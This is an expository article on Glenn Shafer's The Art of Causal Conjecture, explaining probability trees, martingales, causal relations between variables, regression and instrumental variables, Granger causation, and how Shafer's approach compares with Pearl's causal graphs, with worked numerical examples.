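# Glenn Shafer's The Art of Causal Conjecture and causality in probability trees

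## The book's basic idea: causes as steps in nature's probability tree

In his book *The Art of Causal Conjecture* (1996), the American statistician Glenn Shafer builds the foundations of probability and causality on the probability tree, a branching diagram that shows, step by step, how events can unfold and how likely each next step is. Causes are the steps in the tree of an idealised observer, whom Shafer calls nature. People do not see nature's tree, so a claim that one thing affects another is a conjecture about how nature's predictions change as events unfold.

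### Origin and aims

Shafer was already known in artificial intelligence for his first book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which set out a way of measuring how far evidence supports a belief. AI researchers adopted this method in the early 1980s under the name Dempster-Shafer theory. The book on causality grew out of a seminar in Princeton's philosophy department, where Shafer spent part of the academic year 1992-93. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey, Gilbert Harman and Bas van Fraassen took part, as did the statistician Paul Holland.

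AI researchers were then arguing about Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows between variables encode a joint probability distribution. Many people read the arrows causally without saying exactly what that meant. In a 1994 conference paper, *Philosophical foundations for causal networks*, Shafer complained of "mysterious talk" about this and used probability trees to state when a causal reading is justified. In the book's preface, he credits Holland and the computer scientist Judea Pearl with persuading him to deal with experiments and interventions as well.

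In the preface, Shafer also explains why a book on the foundations of probability came out in MIT Press's Artificial Intelligence series. The older sciences require precision, so they mostly study processes uniform enough for good statistical estimates, and they can often describe those processes without mentioning causes. An AI system has to act on much thinner evidence, so its designers feel the lack of a causal language more strongly. Shafer expected statistics to follow eventually. He wanted a framework for stating causal conjectures exactly and comparing them with data, and he did not dispute the maxim that statistics alone cannot prove causation.

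The book has sixteen chapters and eight appendices. The first four chapters cover trees and the meaning of probability, and the next six cover causal relations between events and between variables. Three more abstract chapters then cover general trees and adding detail to a tree. The last three cover statistical measurement, causal models and ways of representing trees.

### The parts of a tree

A small example from *Causal Conjecture*, Shafer's shorter exposition of the theory, introduces the vocabulary. Shafer imagines a society that educates men more than women and usually pays people in proportion to their schooling, within a range that custom sets for each sex. In the tree, a person's sex is determined first, then education, then salary. The table gives the probabilities on the branches and the expected salary (the probability-weighted average) in each situation.

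| Situation | What can happen next | Expected salary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | woman 0.5, man 0.5 | $12 |
| Woman | 8 years of school 0.5, 12 years 0.5 | $10 |
| Man | 12 years of school 0.5, 16 years 0.5 | $14 |
| Woman, 8 years | $8 0.95, $12 0.05 | $8.20 |
| Woman, 12 years | $8 0.05, $12 0.95 | $11.80 |
| Man, 12 years | $12 0.95, $16 0.05 | $12.20 |
| Man, 16 years | $12 0.05, $16 0.95 | $15.80 |

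An event tree is a branching diagram of all the ways events can unfold from one starting point. Putting a probability on every branch, as here, makes it a probability tree. Each node is a *situation*, the state of affairs after certain steps, and a *step* is a move from one situation to one directly below it. A situation includes the history that led to it, so a woman with 12 years of schooling and a man with 12 years are at different nodes. This tree has fifteen situations (counting the eight end points), fourteen steps and eight complete paths from top to bottom.

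A *variable* is a quantity whose value depends only on the complete path, such as salary or years of schooling. A variable is *settled* in a situation if every path still open gives it the same value. Schooling is settled after the second step. Whether the person earns $16 is settled after the first step for a woman, because the answer is then no, but only after the last step for a man. A *cut* is a set of situations such that every complete path passes through exactly one of them. It marks a stage in the story, which need not correspond to a particular clock time. The four situations just after schooling form a cut. A cut can also combine situations from different steps, as in the set made up of "man", "woman, 8 years" and "woman, 12 years".

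The word "event" has two meanings here. In standard probability theory an event is a set of outcomes, which in a tree means a set of complete paths. Shafer calls this a *Moivrean event*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. For example, "the person earns $12" contains four of the eight paths and has probability 0.5 at the start. A *Humean event*, after the philosopher David Hume, happens at a particular point in the tree and consists of one or more steps. A woman's leaving school after eight years is a Humean event with a single step. In *Event trees, situation spaces, chain event graphs, martingale spaces*, the slides of a conference talk, Shafer (2021) identified the cause with a step and the effect with a situation.

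### Expected values and martingales

The expected salaries come from working up the tree. A woman with 8 years of schooling gets $8 with probability 0.95 and $12 with probability 0.05, so her expected salary is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.2. For a woman with 12 years it is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.8. A woman is equally likely to have either amount of schooling, so the expected salary for women is the average of 8.2 and 11.8, which is 10. The corresponding figures for men are 12.2 and 15.8, which average 14. The average of 10 and 14 is the 12 at the top of the tree.

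Every value in the tree is thus the weighted average of the values directly below it. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. In symbols, if M(S) is its value in situation S and p(S,T) is the probability of the step from S to T, then

M(S) = Σ p(S,T) M(T),

where the sum runs over the situations T directly below S. The idea comes from gambling. Suppose a contract pays out whatever the person ends up earning. Its fair price is $12 at the start, falls to $10 if the person is a woman, and rises to $11.80 if she then gets 12 years of schooling. At no point can a holder expect to gain or lose, on average, by keeping it one step longer. Probability textbooks usually reach martingales only after a good deal of measure theory, the advanced mathematics of assigning sizes to sets. Here weighted averages are enough, and in the preface Shafer counts this among the book's contributions to mathematics.

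The changes in a martingale also show what each step does. The first step moves expected salary up or down by 2, and the second by 1.8. The last usually moves it by only 0.2, but one time in twenty by 3.8. When these changes are squared and weighted by their probabilities, the three steps contribute 4, 3.24 and 0.76. These add up to 8, the variance of salary at the start. So in this society, half the variance in pay arises at the step that decides a person's sex.

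That last statement would make no sense in the usual framework, which starts from a *sample space*, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For the salary society the list has eight entries, such as "woman, 8 years, $8" with probability 0.2375, and it doesn't record the order in which things happened. The same sample space could therefore come from a tree that gives a contrary causal account, with salary first and sex and schooling after it. In that tree, expected salary would jump from 12 to its final value at once, and the later steps would not change it.

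Probability trees are a much older tool. Shafer traces them to the thinking of Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the seventeenth century. The book's first appendix contains a translation of a manuscript in which the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens drew probability trees in 1676.

### What makes a tree causal

Anyone who watches events can have a probability tree. An employer has one for the salaries of new recruits, and a better-informed employer has a different one. For Shafer, a tree becomes causal when the observer is nature. *Causality and Responsibility* (Shafer, 2000) describes nature as a superior intelligence that witnesses whatever a human-like witness could conceivably witness and predicts whatever a human-like scientist could conceivably predict. Like people, nature moves through time and learns as events happen, but it can rule out more and its predictions never fail. It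 is still not all-knowing. If nature could predict everything, each step would have probability one and the tree would be a single chain with no branches. Nothing could then make a difference to anything else, so on this view causality requires that more than one outcome is sometimes possible.

If the salary tree is nature's, then when a girl is conceived, nobody, however much they have seen, can do better than even odds on whether she will get 8 or 12 years of schooling. A finer tree may still add steps between conception and the end of schooling. Shafer (2000), in *Nature's Possibilities and Expectations*, supposes that half the girls join the girl scouts, and that three quarters of the scouts but only a quarter of the others finish 12 years. Joining then raises a girl's expected salary from 10 to 10.9, staying out lowers it to 9.1, and the average is still 10. The finer tree shows a cause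 that the coarser one left out, and both are correct. The coarser tree would still be correct even if the proportions of scouts, and of scouts who finish school, drifted so much that nature had no probabilities for them.

Shafer also uses this observer to try to settle the old dispute over whether a probability is a degree of belief or a frequency. Nature's probabilities are beliefs, since they belong to someone who does not yet know what will happen. They are also based on nature's past experience, and future experience confirms them. If nature offered bets at these odds, it would at least roughly break even against any opponent, and in any series of trials an opponent picked out, the frequency of an event would be close to nature's average probability for it. Shafer finds an early form of this idea in Jacob Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who held that God foresees everything but people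 must learn probabilities by long observation. The reconciliation is partly a matter of definition, because Shafer has described an observer whose beliefs fit the frequencies. We cannot conclude from this that such an observer would have a probability for everything, and Shafer admits in the case of the drifting scouts that it might not.

### Why a variable is not a cause

Shafer objects to the way social scientists commonly say that education causes income, because this wording treats a variable as a cause. In *Causal Conjecture*, he writes that a variable is only "a global report on how events come out", read off when the path through the tree is complete. In *The situation of causality*, an essay that builds on the book, he says that variables and Moivrean events are not "situated", meaning that they don't have a place in the tree as causes do. They can still help people detect causes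 and add them up.

In the salary tree, the step that leads to 12 years of schooling raises a woman's expected salary from 10 to 11.8 but lowers a man's from 14 to 12.2. Having 12 years of schooling therefore has no single effect on expected salary, because the effect depends on where in the tree the step occurs. One can still make general claims about schooling and pay, and most of the book is about how to do so. Shafer defines causal relations between variables as regularities in the steps that change them.

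Shafer's view leaves room for the laws that science looks for, and locates them in the rules that govern nature's probabilities from one step to the next. Without such laws, someone used to describing causation in terms of variables may feel that the view gives up too much by treating causes as single events.

### Can anyone know nature's tree?

Shafer argues that people can be right about part of a causal structure, and even practically certain of it, without knowing the whole structure. This answers a possible objection that his definition of "cause" is useless because it depends on nature's tree, which nobody can inspect. People observe statistical regularities, and sometimes the easiest way to explain them is to conjecture a regularity in nature's tree.

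How much this reply achieves depends on what one is guessing at, as *Causality and Responsibility* shows with an example about a cow. Shafer knows from experience that Bessie gives 5 or 7 gallons of milk on a day when she eats silage, and 3 or 5 when she eats hay. His tree is never wrong. But nature sees something in the morning that reveals whether Bessie will give 5 gallons that day whatever she eats. If not, she will give 7 gallons after silage and 3 after hay. Shafer's tree is therefore valid but not causal, and he may never find that out. He is right to rule out 3 gallons after silage and 7 after hay, and this also holds in nature's tree, because nature rules out everything he does and more. But his belief that 5 and 7 gallons are both still possible once Bessie has eaten silage does not hold there.

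So causal claims about impossibilities are safe, and so is the traditional legal notion of cause, on which an act causes a result if the result must follow the act and could not have happened without it. In the book, Shafer had assumed that nature's deeper probabilities would somehow average out to the ones people observe. By 2000 he found this inadequate, partly because it seemed to require nature to have probabilities even for his own free choice of what to feed the cow. He conceded that only probabilities close to zero or one can safely be called causal. In the salary society, the claim that no woman earns $16 and no man $8 is still safe, but the even odds on schooling, and with them the expected salaries of $10 and $14, could look quite different to an observer who saw more.

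The concession also affects what "nature" means. Shafer says that nature is only a metaphor, and he wants it to be a witness, never an actor who throws dice. The claim that nature cannot predict an outcome any better than a throw of dice is testable, and he thinks that saying nature really throws the dice adds nothing testable. Nature is the limit we reach by imagining scientists who see and predict more and more. On that reading, "this is nature's tree" is a claim about the world after all, because it means that nobody, however well placed, could predict better. A single better predictor would refute that claim, though no run of successes could establish it.

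It is less clear whether there is one such limit. The book's first chapter has a section on "many Natures", and in *Causality and Responsibility* Shafer writes that a single ultimate tree, covering everything for all time, is helpful for teaching but unnecessary and perhaps unreasonable. *The situation of causality* also suggests that causal relations may exist only at a certain level of detail. This position seems more defensible because it lets people argue about how schooling affects pay in a given society without first assuming that a complete tree of the world exists.

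## How variables are causally related, and what statistics can show

In the salary society, getting 12 years of schooling raises a woman's expected salary and lowers a man's, so it has no single effect. When a woman gets 12 years rather than 8, her expected schooling rises from 10 years to 12 and her expected salary rises by $1.80. When a man gets 12 years rather than 16, his expected schooling falls from 14 years to 12 and his expected salary falls by $1.80. In both cases, expected salary changes by 90 cents for each year of change in expected schooling. For Shafer, causal relations between variables are regularities like this one in how expected values or probabilities change together on the steps of nature's tree.

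### Variables with no common causes

In the simplest relation, two variables are *causally uncorrelated*, which means that no step in nature's tree changes the expected value of both. Since causes are steps, such variables have no common causes. In an example from *Causal Conjecture*, John has $1 and is equally likely to bet it on a fair coin or keep it. X is 1 if he bets and 0 if he doesn't, and Y is the number of dollars he ends up with. John's decision changes the expected value of X from 0.5 to 1 or 0, but the expected value of Y stays at 1 because the bet is fair. If he bets, the toss changes the expected value of Y to 2 or 0, but X is already settled at 1.

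Causally uncorrelated variables are also uncorrelated in the ordinary sense, which means that their covariance, E(XY) − E(X)E(Y), is zero. For John, E(XY) is 0.5 at the start, and so is E(X)E(Y). The same is true in every situation in the tree, for a reason that also leads to a formula for regression. Write ΔE(X) for the change in the expected value of X on a step. Along any complete path, these changes add up to the difference between the final value of X and its expected value at the start. The same goes for Y. To get the covariance, multiply the two sums and average over all paths. Products that pair a change on one step with a change on a later step average out to zero, because expected values are martingales and their later changes have an average of zero whatever has happened before. Only products from the same step remain:

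Cov(X,Y) = Σ p · ΔE(X) · ΔE(Y),

where the sum runs over all steps below the situation and p is the probability, in that situation, that the step will be taken. If no step changes both expected values, every term is zero.

It follows that if two variables are correlated in some situation, some later step affects both. This is a version of what philosophers call the principle of the common cause, which Shafer discusses in a section of the book. A common cause in this sense need not be a third background factor. If cigarettes cause cancer, smoking a cigarette is a common cause of both the number of cigarettes smoked and the cancer.

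*Causal independence* is a stronger relation, in which no step changes the probabilities of both variables. John's example fails this test because his decision to bet raises the probability of ending up with $2 from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of ending up with $1 from 0.5 to zero. Shafer treats causal uncorrelatedness as more fundamental because it can hold even where nature's regularities are too weak to give a full joint distribution.

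### Linear sign

The positive relations come from asking how the causes of one variable bear on another. For events, the book's definition is qualitative. As Shoesmith (1998) quotes it in *Reviews of The Art of Causal Conjecture*, one event is a positive sign of another if the steps that change the probability of the first also change the probability of the second in the same direction. For variables, one can ask for a constant proportion. X is a *linear sign* of Y if there is a number b, the sign coefficient, such that

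ΔE(Y) = b · ΔE(X)

on every step where the expected value of X changes.

Shafer illustrates this with Sally, who smokes 0, 1 or 2 cigarettes. If she smokes the first, she may cross a busy street, and whether or not she crosses, she may then smoke a second. If she doesn't smoke the first, she may host a barbecue. Each choice has even odds. At the end, her chance of cancer is 0.05 + 0.05W, where W is the number of cigarettes she smoked, plus 1 if she crossed the street or hosted the barbecue. Let X be the number of cigarettes, and let Y be 1 if she gets cancer and 0 if she doesn't, so that the expected value of Y is her chance of cancer. At the start, the expected value of X is 0.75 and the expected value of Y is 0.1125.

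| Step | Change in expected cigarettes | Change in chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes the first cigarette | +0.75 | +0.0375 |
| Does not smoke it | −0.75 | −0.0375 |
| Crosses a busy street | 0 | +0.025 |
| Does not cross | 0 | −0.025 |
| Smokes a second cigarette | +0.5 | +0.025 |
| Does not smoke a second | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| Hosts a barbecue | 0 | +0.025 |
| Does not host one | 0 | −0.025 |

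Wherever the expected number of cigarettes changes, the chance of cancer changes 0.05 times as much, so b = 0.05. Crossing the street changes only the chance of cancer. The definition permits this because it puts no condition on steps that don't change the expected value of X.

The relation is therefore asymmetric. The number of cigarettes is a linear sign of cancer, but cancer is not a linear sign of the number of cigarettes, because crossing the street affects the number of cigarettes but not cancer. The relation also implies an order in time. If b is not zero, Y cannot be settled before X, because as long as X is unsettled, some later step will change the expected value of X and therefore that of Y.

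Shafer prefers to sum this up by saying that all the causes of X are also causes of Y, rather than that "smoking causes cancer". The causes here are Sally's separate decisions to smoke, along with any stressful events that a finer tree might show to make those decisions more likely. Shafer's wording is also the stronger claim. If something made Sally smoke more without changing her chance of cancer, the number of cigarettes would no longer be a linear sign of cancer, but most people would still say that smoking causes it.

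### Scored sign and tracking

Few real relations are straight lines. The harm from cigarettes might level off, for instance, so that lung disease grows with the logarithm of the number smoked. X is a *scored sign* of Y if there is a function g, the score function, such that

ΔE(Y) = ΔE(g(X))

on every step that changes any of the probabilities for X.

The definition of a scored sign drops linearity but is stricter in another way, as a second version of Sally's story shows. She first goes to a party or stays home. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 cigarettes are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 if she goes, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 if she doesn't. The expected number of cigarettes is one in both cases, but her chance of cancer is 0.15 after the party and 0.10 at home. The number of cigarettes, X, is still a linear sign of cancer, with b = 0.05, because the first step leaves its expected value unchanged. It isn't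 a scored sign with score function 0.05x, because that step changes the probabilities for X and the chance of cancer but not the expected value of 0.05X.

*Tracking* is the most demanding of the three relations. X tracks Y if for every function h of Y there is a function k of X such that

ΔE(h(Y)) = ΔE(k(X))

on every step taken before X is settled. This amounts to saying that at the moment X is settled, its value is all that nature needs to predict Y. Shafer's example is a fair coin spun eight times, with X the number of heads in the first six spins and Y the number in all eight. Once six spins have given three heads, the probabilities of three, four and five heads in all are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whatever order the heads came in. In the original story about Sally, cigarettes do not track cancer. If she stops at one, her chance of cancer is 0.15 if she crossed the street and 0.10 if she didn't.

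Tracking implies scored sign, but linear sign neither implies nor follows from either of them. Each relation keeps one familiar kind of statistical prediction stable from situation to situation.

| Relation | What stays the same in different situations |
|---|---|
| X is a linear sign of Y | The regression coefficient of Y on X, which equals b |
| X is a scored sign of Y | The expected value of Y given X = x, up to an added constant; it equals g(x) plus a number that depends on the situation |
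| X tracks Y | The probability of each value of Y given X = x, until X is settled |

Scored sign and tracking, unlike linear sign, do not require X to come first. Suppose the first step determines whether Y is 25 or 36, and the second determines whether X is the positive or the negative square root of Y. Then X is a scored sign of Y, with g(x) = x², and also tracks Y, although X is determined later. Shafer takes this as another reason not to use "cause" for every causal relation, since a cause is not supposed to come after its effect.

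### Regression as an average over steps

The regression coefficient is the slope of the straight line that predicts Y from X with the smallest average squared error. It equals Cov(X,Y) divided by the variance of X. The formula for covariance turns both parts of this fraction into sums over steps:

b = Σ p · ΔE(X) · ΔE(Y) / Σ p · (ΔE(X))².

Steps that leave the expected value of X unchanged add nothing to either sum. On the other steps, ΔE(X) · ΔE(Y) equals the ratio ΔE(Y)/ΔE(X) times (ΔE(X))². So the regression coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios, and each step's weight is p · (ΔE(X))², where p is the step's probability. If the ratio is the same on every step that changes the expected value of X, the regression coefficient equals that ratio in every situation where X still varies.

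At the start of Sally's tree, the two branches of the first step have a combined weight of 0.75², or 0.5625. The steps that decide on a second cigarette have a combined weight of 0.125, because she reaches them only half the time and they change expected cigarettes by 0.5. The first step therefore accounts for nine elevenths of the total weight.

Shafer admits that we can't often expect the ratio to be exactly constant. Because the regression coefficient is an average, the ratio only needs to be roughly constant. Suppose a second cigarette added 0.06 to the chance of cancer instead of 0.05. The ratio would be about 0.053 on the first step and 0.06 on the later ones. The regression coefficient would be 0.0545 at the start and 0.06 after the first cigarette, which is close agreement by the standards of real data.

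Similarly, in the salary society, the step that settles a person's sex changes expected schooling by two years and expected salary by $2, a ratio of $1 a year. The next step has a ratio of 90 cents, as we saw, and both steps have the same weight. A regression of salary on schooling for the whole society therefore gives 95 cents a year, while separate regressions for women and men give 90 cents each. Schooling is nearly a linear sign of salary. But half the weight behind the 95 cents comes from the step that settles a person's sex, and few people would call the change in expected salary at that step an effect of schooling. A regression coefficient can thus combine the effects of very different causes, even when it is stable.

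Statisticians often defend linear regression by saying that it needs less data than estimating a whole set of conditional probabilities. Shafer adds that its causal interpretation also requires less regularity in nature. Even with unlimited data to estimate every conditional probability for cancer given smoking, one could find that only the slope had a stable causal meaning.

### From stable statistics to a conjecture

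People don't see the steps of nature's tree, but they can often compare groups with different histories. In Sally's tree, the regression line for cancer is 0.075 + 0.05x at the start. It becomes 0.1 + 0.05x once she has smoked a cigarette and crossed the street, and 0.05 + 0.05x if she has smoked but not crossed. An epidemiologist who studied many Sallys, and sorted the smokers by whether they had crossed busy streets, would find parallel lines at different heights. If groups sorted in other ways also had the same slope, the simplest explanation might be that smoking is a linear sign of cancer. Clearly different slopes would count against that conjecture. But the groups have to be based on what happened before the smoking was over. People who later sought treatment for a cough, for example, do not correspond to any situation in which their smoking was still undecided.

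This reasoning goes from an observed regularity to a possible explanation, and there may be others. Shafer illustrates this with two trees for the variables X1 and X2, each of which is 0 or 1. In the simpler tree, X1 is 0 with probability 0.8, and X2 is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever X1 was. In nature's tree, the first step has three branches. With probability 0.4, nature sees that X1 is 0 and also sees something that makes X2 = 0 nine times as likely as X2 = 1. With probability 0.4, it sees that X1 is 0 and something that makes X2 = 1 nine times as likely as X2 = 0. With probability 0.2, it sees that X1 is 1, and X2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

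Both trees give a probability of 0.4 to each of the two outcomes with X1 = 0, and 0.1 to each of the two with X1 = 1. No amount of data on X1 and X2 alone could distinguish the trees, but their causal relations differ. If the simpler tree were nature's, X1 and X2 would be causally independent and X1 would track X2. In nature's actual tree, two of the three first branches change the expected values of both variables. A regression of X2 on X1 doesn't show this because the ratios in the step formula are 2, −2 and 0 on the three branches, and the first two have equal weights, so they cancel. X1 and X2 are therefore uncorrelated in every situation in nature's tree, but they are not causally uncorrelated.

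The example depends on when nature sees the helpful clue. If nature had seen X1 first and the clue a moment later, the simpler tree would have been a correct simplification of nature's tree, and it would have had the causal relations it appears to have. To find out which order is right, someone would have to discover the clue and learn when it becomes available.

Even a correct conjecture may not apply far beyond the society it came from. In the girl-scout version of the salary story, Shafer asks what would happen if a parents' organisation raised the share of girls who join from half to 90 percent. If scouts and non-scouts kept finishing 12 years of school at their old rates, 70 percent of women would finish. But the society might still limit 12 years of schooling to half of its women, and then scouts would do no better than anyone else. We can't tell from the original tree which would happen.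 A mother can sensibly use the tree to advise one daughter, but it may no longer apply once all the parents change their behaviour, because that changes the society.

### Supply, demand and rainfall

In the book's preface, Shafer predicted that econometricians would want to relate these ideas to their own concepts. In equation form, X is a linear sign of Y with coefficient b exactly when Y = bX + E and the leftover term E is causally uncorrelated with X. In any regression, the leftover term is statistically uncorrelated with X. Someone who reads the regression as a linear sign also conjectures that X and E are uncorrelated because no event affects them both. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), the philosopher David Papineau gives independence a similar role when he explains the success of causal inference by systems of laws with independent inputs from outside.

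Economists also use equations that aren't regressions at all. The textbook case is a market, say for wheat, with price P and quantity sold Q:

Demand: Q = αP + U1

Supply: Q = βP + U2

Here α and β measure how buyers and sellers respond to price, and U1 and U2 stand for changes in their willingness to buy and sell. Some events affect both sides of the market, so U1 and U2 are causally correlated with each other and with price P and quantity Q. We therefore cannot determine α or β from data on P and Q alone.

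The economist Jan Tinbergen suggested a way out in 1930, which Shafer restates in terms of causes. Suppose we can measure rainfall, R, and the events that affect it change what farmers will supply but not what buyers will demand. The supply equation becomes

Q = βP + γR + U2,

with R causally uncorrelated with U1 and with the new U2. Take any step that changes expected rainfall. Since it leaves the expected value of U1 alone, the demand equation requires expected quantity to change by exactly α times the change in expected price. If a step towards drought raises the expected price by 10 cents and lowers expected sales by 3 tons, then α is −30 tons per dollar. Rainfall is a linear sign of both price and quantity, and α is the ratio of the two sign coefficients. In data, one estimates it by dividing the covariance of R and Q by the covariance of R and P, provided the second isn't zero.

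The argument depends on the claim that rain and demand have no common causes, and it would fail if wet weather also kept shoppers at home. But the claim is about particular events that a farmer or a grain merchant could dispute, so it is easier to judge than an assumption that an error term is uncorrelated with a variable.

### Granger causation

For data that arrive over time, econometricians often use a test that goes back to Clive Granger. One series *Granger-causes* another if its past values improve predictions of the other series beyond what that series' own past allows. In symbols, if Z1, Z2, … is the combined record of X and Y, then Y does not Granger-cause X when

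P(Xn | X1, …, Xn−1) = P(Xn | Z1, …, Zn−1).

This has a causal meaning only if the probabilities on the right are nature's. In that case, Shafer says that the combined series *unfolds in nature*, which means that nature sees its values in order and that the values so far track the next one, so nothing else nature has seen would improve the prediction. Under that assumption, "Y does not Granger-cause X" means that the past values of X together track the next value of X.

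Researchers usually test this second tracking claim and assume the first, although the first is much harder to believe. A record of barometer readings improves forecasts of rain, so in a study with only those two series the barometer would Granger-cause the rain. If the record also included air pressure itself, an accurate barometer would not improve the forecasts. Granger was aware of this problem, and in 1980 he began from an imagined series that contained all the knowledge in the universe at each moment, but real studies have only a handful of series. Shafer complains that the apparent rigour of such tests draws attention to the assumptions that are easiest to test and away from those that matter most for causality.

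Shafer concedes that translating Granger causation into tracking adds nothing to the concept, but the translation shows what a weaker claim would look like. Linear sign and causal uncorrelatedness allow unmeasured causes to intervene at any point. An economist who uses rainfall to estimate demand must believe that rain and demand have no common causes, but need not believe that the data contain everything nature could use to predict the price of wheat.

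## Shafer's trees and Pearl's causal graphs

The causal relations described so far concern events that take their own course. Often people want to know what would happen if someone intervened, for instance if a government fixed the price of wheat. Judea Pearl designed his causal graphs for such questions. In 1995 the statistics journal *Biometrika* published a long paper by Pearl on the subject, with comments from other researchers and his reply. Shafer, whose book was about to appear, wrote one of the comments.

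### What a causal graph represents

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable is a function of its *parents*, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and of a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent of one another. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable,

P(x1, …, xn) = Π P(xi | pai),

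where pai stands for the values of the parents of Xi. An intervention, written do(X=x), deletes the equation that normally determines X, puts the value x in its place and leaves every other equation alone. In the product, the factor for X drops out. The causal effect of X on Y is the probability distribution that Y has in the altered model.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, used an example in which farmers growing oats fumigate the soil to control eelworms. The farmers decide for themselves which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which the researcher doesn't know. The number of birds and other predators that eat eelworms is also related to last year's population. A simple comparison of treated and untreated plots would therefore mix the effect of the fumigant with the effect of earlier infestation.

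Pearl's graph has seven variables: last year's eelworms, the birds, the eelworms at three points in the current season, fumigation and yield. From the graph he derived a formula for the effect of fumigation on yield that uses only fumigation, yield and the three eelworm counts from the current season, so the birds and last year's eelworms don't have to be measured. The graph also shows that the formula would fail if an unmeasured factor affected both yield and the eelworms at the end of the season, but would still hold if the factor instead affected yield and the eelworms just after treatment.

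### Shafer's objections

Shafer called the paper innovative and useful, and he agreed that a causal graph gives a clear understanding of causality when it fits the problem. "But how often does it fit?" he asked. In his experience, people became uncomfortable with almost any extensive example. Pearl uses the same graph to express a joint distribution and to predict the effects of interventions. Shafer found it hard to agree that every causal connection is an opportunity to intervene, or that the simplest interventions remove one variable from its usual mechanism.

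His example was the birds. In Pearl's graph, an intervention on the birds would set their number exactly and change the oat yield only through the eelworms they eat. Shafer replied that any real attempt to control the birds would surely fail to fix their number and might affect the crop in other ways. Nets that kept the birds out, for example, might also shade the oats.

Shafer had met such objections when he defended causal claims for graphs himself, and he wrote that his failure to overcome them had led him to probability trees. Some steps in nature's tree are opportunities for people to intervene and others are just part of how the world works, but both kinds are causes.

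Pearl's estimate for fumigation doesn't require anyone to control the birds, so they don't undermine it. The epidemiologist James Robins pointed out in another comment on Pearl's paper that one can define a weaker kind of causal graph, in which only the treatments of interest need to be open to manipulation. Shafer's objection applies to the stronger claim that every arrow in the graph describes the result of a possible intervention.

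### A causal graph inside nature's tree

Shafer also translated Pearl's graph into his own terms. Number the variables so that every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one. Pearl's assumptions then correspond to two conditions on nature's tree:

- If i is less than j, Xi is settled before Xj.
- At any point where Xi−1 has just been settled, nature's probability that Xi will equal xi is P(xi | pai).

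Together these imply that, at every point in the tree, each variable is independent of all variables not downstream of it, given its parents.

The second condition is strict. Suppose a wet June increases the number of eelworms at the end of the season and affects nothing else in the graph. Pearl can treat the rain as part of the disturbance for that last count. But if nature sees the rain before the previous count is settled, nature's probabilities for the last count no longer depend only on that count's parents. The graph would still correctly predict the effects of interventions, but it would fail Shafer's condition.

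To find Pearl's causal effect of Xi = x on Y in nature's tree, Shafer proceeds as follows:

1. Go to each point where Xi−1 has just been settled, so that all the variables before Xi have their values.
2. From there, follow the tree to the point where Xi is settled at x.
3. Read off nature's probability at that point that Y will equal y.
4. Average these probabilities, giving each the probability of the starting point in step 1 as its weight.

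The result shows how much steps towards x tend to promote y. Shafer argued that it has causal meaning because it describes how the world works, whether or not people could bring about those steps.

### The translation in numbers

In a simpler farming example, soil is rich (Z = 1) or poor (Z = 0) with equal probability. Farmers fumigate (X = 1) 80 percent of rich fields and 20 percent of poor ones. The probability of a good crop (Y = 1) is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4Z. In the graph, arrows run from soil to fumigation, from soil to crop and from fumigation to crop.

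| Field | Probability of this combination | Probability of a good crop |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, fumigated | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rich, untreated | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Poor, fumigated | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Poor, untreated | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An observer will find good crops on 62 percent of the fumigated fields and 18 percent of the others. Shafer's average starts from the two points where the soil type has just been determined, each with probability 0.5. If the farmer then fumigates, the probability of a good crop is 0.7 on rich soil and 0.3 on poor soil, which average 0.5. If the farmer doesn't, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. Fumigation therefore raises the probability of a good crop by 0.2 on average, less than half the observed difference of 0.44.

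Pearl's method gives the same answer. Deleting the equation for fumigation leaves

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) · P(Z=z) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This calculation doesn't use the farmers' own probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, so the averages would still be 0.5 and 0.3 if nature had no probabilities for what farmers decide. This helps Shafer, who later doubted that nature must have probabilities for his own free choices. In his 2021 talk, he wanted a richer theory of probability that would allow decisions as causes.

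The step formula for regression shows where the observed 0.44 comes from. When the soil turns out to be rich, the probability of fumigation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and that of a good crop from 0.4 to 0.66. The ratio of the two changes is 0.26/0.3, or about 0.867, and it is the same when the soil turns out to be poor. When the farmer decides whether to fumigate, the ratio is 0.2 on either soil. The soil steps have a combined weight of 0.09 and the farmers' decisions a combined weight of 0.16, so the regression slope is

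(0.09 × 0.867 + 0.16 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 0.44.

Statisticians would say that soil confounds the comparison between treated and untreated fields. In the tree, this means that the slope combines the effect of the farmers' decisions with the effect of earlier steps that changed the prospects for both fumigation and the crop.

### Choosing a cut

Shafer's averages do not depend on the two conditions for a graph. They require only a cut across nature's tree and some event or variable that picks out the steps below the cut whose effect we want to average. In the farming example, the cut comes just after the soil is settled. We could also put it at the start. Untreated fields would then have an average probability of 0.18, and fumigated fields 0.62, because four fifths of the fumigated fields are on rich soil. Both pairs of averages describe the tree correctly, but only the later cut separates the farmers'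 decisions from the soil.

In an observational study, researchers often specify the cut by choosing which variables to adjust for, such as soil. If drainage also affected both the farmers' decisions to fumigate and the crop, a cut based on soil alone would still mix different causes. In a randomised experiment, the design provides the cut. If a coin toss decides which fields to fumigate, the cut comes just before the toss. Good crops will appear on about 50 percent of fumigated fields and 30 percent of the others, even if nobody has tested the soil. The soil steps no longer change the probability of fumigation, so they have no weight in the regression.

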